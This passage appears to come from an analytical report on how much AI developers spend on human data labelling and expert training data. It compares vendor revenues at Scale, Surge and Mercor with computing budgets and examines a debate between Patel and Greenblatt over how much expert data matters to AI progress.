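Press reports mix actual revenue with annualised rates. Revenue for a year or half-year is what a vendor billed its customers over that period. An annualised rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is far higher than revenue for any past year.

| Company | Date | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Revenue for the year |
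| | 2025 | Just under $1 billion | Revenue for the year |
| Surge AI | 2024 | $1.2 billion | Annualised, an outside estimate |
| | 2025 | $1.4 billion | Revenue for the year, weakly sourced |
| Mercor | End of 2023 | $1 million | Annualised |
| | End of 2024 | $34.6 million | Annualised |
| | 2025 | About $361 million | Revenue for the year, calculated below |
| | End of 2025 | $760 million | Annualised |
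| | First half of 2026 | $614 million | Revenue for six months |
| | June 2026 | $2 billion | Annualised |
| | End of October 2026 | $3 billion | Annualised, an outside estimate |

Scale's figures are the company's own, as reported in Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). The article also puts Scale's total revenue since its founding in 2016 at $2.5 billion, so the company took in at most about $630 million in all the years before 2024, including the two in which RLHF became the standard method.

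Scale had expected much more revenue in 2025. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, quote a Bloomberg report that it was forecasting $2 billion. Meta then bought 49% of the company in June 2025, which gave other developers a reason not to show Scale their unreleased models. According to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year before pulling back, and OpenAI began winding down its work with the company. Customers could take the same work elsewhere, so Scale's slow growth is poor evidence of weak demand for human work. Some of its revenue also isn't for human data. Its finance chief told CNBC (*Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky*, 2025) that the data business had grown every month since the deal, but that he expected software applications to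 become the main source of revenue.

Surge's revenue is harder to establish because the company is private and for years took no outside investment. Sacra's *Surge AI* puts its annualised revenue at $1.2 billion in 2024, with growth coming mainly from about 12 leading AI developers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports more than $1 billion a year. The $1.4 billion figure for 2025 comes from a profile of Surge's founder, *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026), which gives no source for it. That figure could easily be wrong by a few hundred million dollars.

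The totals at the start of this section are the sums of the three companies' figures for each year. The 2024 total is probably too high because it treats Surge's annualised rate as a year's revenue, so the growth since then is probably understated. Both totals leave out dozens of smaller vendors and the work developers do themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" of environment building.

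### Mercor's first half of 2026

Mercor recruits professionals to write tasks and grade models' answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of an American report, says Mercor's revenue rose 70% year on year to $614 million in the first half of 2026 and exceeded its revenue for all of 2025. These claims are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that revenue fell from about $361 million in the first half of 2025 to less than $253 million in the second.

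If the 70% figure compared the first halves of two years, Mercor would have taken in $361 million between January and June 2025, or $60 million a month. But Palazzolo reports in *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups* that early in 2025 Mercor's chief executive put annualised revenue at $100 million, or about $8 million a month.

According to the original report, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor's $614 million was 70% more than its revenue in all of 2025, so the $361 million is for the full year. That is plausible given the annualised rates in the table, most of which come from Sacra. The $361 million falls between two estimates of what Mercor would have brought in as its annualised rate rose from $34.6 million to $760 million over the year, which are about $235 million with steady percentage growth and about $397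 million with straight-line growth.

The $614 million is gross revenue, meaning everything that customers paid. 茄子 reports that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, which would be around $410 million in six months. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind assistants like ChatGPT, accounted for 91% of the revenue. If their contracts paid out at the same rate, they spent about $370 million on human labour through this one vendor in half a year. (Meta's 1.4 million preference labels for Llama 2 would have cost about $1.9 million at 2023 prices.)

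Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so its payments to contractors grew a little more slowly than its revenue, though they still grew a great deal.

None of these companies publishes how much of its revenue comes from preference labels and how much from tasks, rubrics and environments. Barber and Denain note that Mercor, Surge and other firms that used to sell mainly human-labelled data now also sell environments. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments. Spending on ordinary preference labels could have fallen sharply even as total spending rose, which is roughly what one would expect if AI feedback replaced bulk comparisons while verifiable rewards created a need for new tasks.

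### What experts earn

Developers are also hiring more expensive people. In 2025, about 20% of contractors at the vendor Labelbox earned over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned over $120, according to Labelbox figures cited by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

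Lee and colleagues used a rate of $0.11 per 50 words for ordinary labelling, which comes to about $33 an hour for someone who reads 250 words a minute. A lawyer paid $400 an hour costs about 12 times as much. If the vendor keeps a third of what the customer pays, as Mercor does, the developer pays $600 an hour for that lawyer.

These numbers show that developers now buy judgments they hardly bought at all when RLHF began. The 12-fold difference isn't evidence that the same person earns more for the same job than in 2023, because the $400 is the top of an advertised range for one kind of lawyer and the $33 is a list price for a different kind of work.

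A rise in average pay wouldn't by itself be evidence against the cost explanation. Suppose a developer pays for 90 hours of ordinary labelling at $20 an hour and 10 hours of expert work at $100, for a total of $2,800, or $28 an hour on average. If an AI judge takes over all the ordinary labelling, the average rises to $100 an hour while the bill falls to $1,000. But total spending rose too, because developers hired more experts as well as dropping cheaper labellers.

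Chinese developers could hire at home for less, but the six largest reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, published in November 2026, attributes the estimate to Forbes, which got it from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Mercor apparently expects more such spending. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win clients that include Chinese developers (The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

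### What developers planned to spend

OpenAI once expected its data costs to fall. In October 2024, Weinberg (2024) reported in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* that the company's financial projections put data costs at $500 million for the year. The projections had those costs falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* (2024) lists figures from the same documents of $3 billion for training, $2 billion for running the models and $700 million for salaries.

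This is the best documentary evidence that a leading developer expected to save money on data. PC Gamer guesses that OpenAI was planning to train more on AI-generated material, which would be consistent with lower spending. But the projections give no reason for the decline, and "data" may well include licences for publishers' archives, which have nothing to do with labelling.

OpenAI's plan changed within about a year. ForkLog reported that the company intended to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is 40 times the earlier forecast for the end of the decade. The two forecasts probably cover different categories, but a change of definition can't plausibly explain the shift from a planned cut of 60% to a planned increase of 700%.

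Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. They compare this with the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026, and conclude that spending on computing will "dwarf" spending on environments.

That comparison uses figures from two companies, and Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that OpenAI would spend about $30 billion in total in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. If Anthropic's research computing in 2026 were also a fifth of OpenAI's, it would be $3.8 billion, and the ratio would be less than 4 to 1. Anthropic has grown very quickly since then, so the true ratio is probably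 between this and the original ratio. The $1 billion was also only under discussion, and part of any such budget pays for software and vendors' profits.

It's safer to compare OpenAI with itself:

| Year | Human data | Computing | Ratio of computing to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $500 million (all data) | $3 billion (projected training costs) | 6 to 1 |
| 2024 | $500 million (all data) | $5 billion (estimated research and development) | 10 to 1 |
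| 2025 | $1 billion (experts and environments) | Over $9 billion (projected training costs) | 9 to 1 |

The figure of over $9 billion comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, which gives up to $19 billion for 2026. OpenAI has since revised its forecasts and now expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030 (The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*), so even $19 billion may be too low.

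### Did labelling cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang seem to reach the opposite conclusion, estimating that in 2024 the AI industry spent 3.1 times as much on data labelling as on the computing used to train its leading models.

The labelling total is the sum of the estimated revenues of the major vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The computing total is the sum of the reported costs of the final training runs of leading models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. The ratio of 3.1 is the labelling total divided by the computing total.

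The two sums cover different activities. Vendors' revenue includes data for experiments, for unreleased models, and for customers who trained none of the six models. The computing total includes only each model's final training run. Zhu and Kang call this computing cost "marginal" and acknowledge that it excludes data centres and the research that comes before training.

That research is most of the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. The rest went on smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. They find the same pattern at two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending before listing on the stock exchange. Multiplying each company's share by 3.1 gives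 a corrected comparison:

| If final runs are the same share of computing as at | Share | Labelling as a share of all research and development computing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 30% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 38% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 70% |

Computing costs more than labelling in every row, and more than three times as much with OpenAI's share. The industry's largest spenders probably resembled OpenAI more than MiniMax, whose research computing cost $141 million.

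The figure is lower still in OpenAI's own budget, which projected $500 million for data in 2024, about equal to the cost of its final training runs and a tenth of the cost of all its research computing. Other developers may have relied more on outside labour, or vendors' revenue may include a lot of work unrelated to leading models. The combined revenue of Scale, Surge and Mercor that year was less than half of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing.

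Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The labelling market can't have grown that fast. If vendors earned about $2.1 billion in 2024, an 88-fold rise would mean they earned $24 million in total in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Scale alone having reached $630 million by then.

They attribute most of the 88-fold growth to Mercor, which went from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue faster than any company before it, and they don't expect such growth to continue. But $100 million is less than a twentieth of the total, too little to explain an 88-fold increase. The figure makes sense only if it somehow averages the vendors' separate growth rates. Suppose an established vendor doubles its sales from $500 million to $1 billion and a newcomer grows from $1 million to $100 million. Their combined sales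 grow 2.2-fold, but the average of their growth rates, 2 and 100, is 51, because it counts both vendors equally even though the newcomer's sales are much smaller.

Zhu and Kang also give two examples. MiniMax trained its M1 model on about 140,000 samples using roughly $500,000 of computing. At $100 a sample, human labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotations that they value at about $60,000. The labelling figures estimate what the data would cost to make from scratch. They don't show what anyone spent, since a developer that finds the answers already written pays close to nothing.

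### How a lower price can raise total spending

When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and they may buy so much more that they spend more in total. Economists describe this with the elasticity of demand, *e*. In the simplest model,

quantity = A × price^(−e), so total spending = A × price^(1 − e)

where *A* is a constant. If *e* is 0.5 and the price falls by 90%, the buyer takes 3.2 times as much and the bill falls by about two-thirds. If *e* is 1.3, the buyer takes 20 times as much and the bill doubles. The buyer in the second case may have switched to the cheaper product purely to save money.

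For language models, the relevant price is the price of scoring an attempt. It fell because AI judges and automatic checks reduced the human time each attempt needs, even though an hour of that time hasn't become any cheaper. Developers responded by training on many more attempts and in many more subjects, and they still need people for the parts that machines can't do.

RLTHF sends people only the pairs that an AI judge probably got wrong, which are about 6% of the total. This cuts the average cost of human labour from $1 to about 6 cents per pair. But if the saving leads a developer to use more than about 17 times as many pairs, it will spend more on human labour in total than before.

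Budgets also grew because investors and customers gave these companies far more money to spend in 2025 than in 2023, and some of it would have gone to human data whatever the training method. OpenAI's figures suggest that the share spent on human work may have fallen even as the total rose. Data was a sixth of projected training costs in 2024, while experts and environments were at most a ninth in 2025. At the 2024 ratio, OpenAI would have spent over $1.5 billion on people in 2025 instead of $1 billion. The definitions don't quite match, so the saving is only a rough estimate.

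Developers may therefore have changed methods to save money even though total spending on human work rose. A proper test would require knowing what they would have spent on people without AI judges and checkers, which nobody has observed. The rising totals do count against the stronger claim that developers changed methods because they were unwilling or unable to pay for human expertise. Companies that plan to spend billions of dollars on experts are evidently willing to pay when they think the work will improve the model.

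### How much the human work matters

In August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about how much human expert data improves models (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*). Patel thinks this data "underlies most of the AI progress today". Greenblatt thinks paying for more of it has made little difference.

Patel's case starts from coding. Between GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026, he says, developers built an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns expert judgment into environments and worked examples. He doubts that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 good at programming without those experts, and expects the same to hold for running a company or a chip factory. He also points to a press report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, the seller of training tasks where Erdil and colleagues work. (The industry is smaller than he suggests if he means annual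 sales. Scale, Surge and Mercor together were probably taking in between $5 billion and $6 billion a year by late 2026, even at Mercor's annualised rate.)

Greenblatt replied that environments improved after 2024 mainly because developers learned which ones to build and how to structure them, and because AI models now do much of the building. He thinks that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a huge difference. When Patel cited the price of Mechanize, Greenblatt asked how developers divide their money between computing and data, and guessed 10 or 20 to 1 in favour of computing, close to the ratios for OpenAI above. He argued that if spending is a guide to importance, computing matters more than data.

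Patel answered that oil is about 1.5% of the world's economic output, and the economy would still stop without it.

Greenblatt believes AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having experts label or create individual pieces of data. The cap would not apply to research into better ways of making data, which he counts as ordinary research.

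The oil analogy doesn't really answer this claim, because Patel is describing what would happen if the input disappeared, while Greenblatt would still let each company spend $100 million on it. Both could be right if the first $100 million buys the data that a developer can't do without and the next $900 million adds much less. The remaining disagreement is about how well computing, researchers and AI-generated tasks can substitute for the missing experts.

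A simple model shows how much depends on that. Suppose progress is proportional to

computing^(1 − s) × data^s

where *s* is data's share of their combined cost. This is a standard way to describe inputs that can partly replace each other. At 20 to 1, *s* is about 0.048, and cutting a $1 billion data budget to $100 million slows progress by 10%. At 10 to 1, *s* is about 0.091 and the loss is 19%. Both are within Greenblatt's limit. If computing is useless without a fixed amount of expert data for each dollar of it, though, the same cut slows progress by 90%.

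The evidence on whether AI can replace human work leans towards Greenblatt's view but doesn't settle the question. AI models can write rubrics about as useful as human ones when they have a good answer to work from, and DeepSeek's agents build and check many of its coding tasks. Greenblatt adds that Anthropic doesn't seem to employ large numbers of mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields. However, according to EconoTimes, Mercor reported that training an open Qwen model on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists raised its success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. That is a large gain from a small dataset, but Mercor sells such tasks, and the result doesn't show how well AI-written tasks would have worked.

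Patel's point that computing is easier to scale up than data is better than his point about oil. If developers can't get as much good expert work as they want, its share of their budget will understate its importance to them. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only thing holding back the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. That would make expert data a bottleneck that money can't easily remove, much like the weekly wait for preference labels.

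Large budgets for expert data are also compatible with Greenblatt's view. A developer with $19 billion of computing could add $900 million of expert data, which is less than 5% of that sum. The purchase would be worthwhile if the data helped as much as 5% more computing, so the developer could make it without believing that most progress depends on experts.

Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running a related experiment. They are training models with today's best methods on datasets from each year since 2019, and with each year's methods on 2026 data. Greenblatt pointed out that pretraining data has improved mostly because researchers learned to filter it, and hardly at all because companies paid experts to write it. So even if the experiment finds that data has a large effect, it wouldn't show that the effect came from paying experts.
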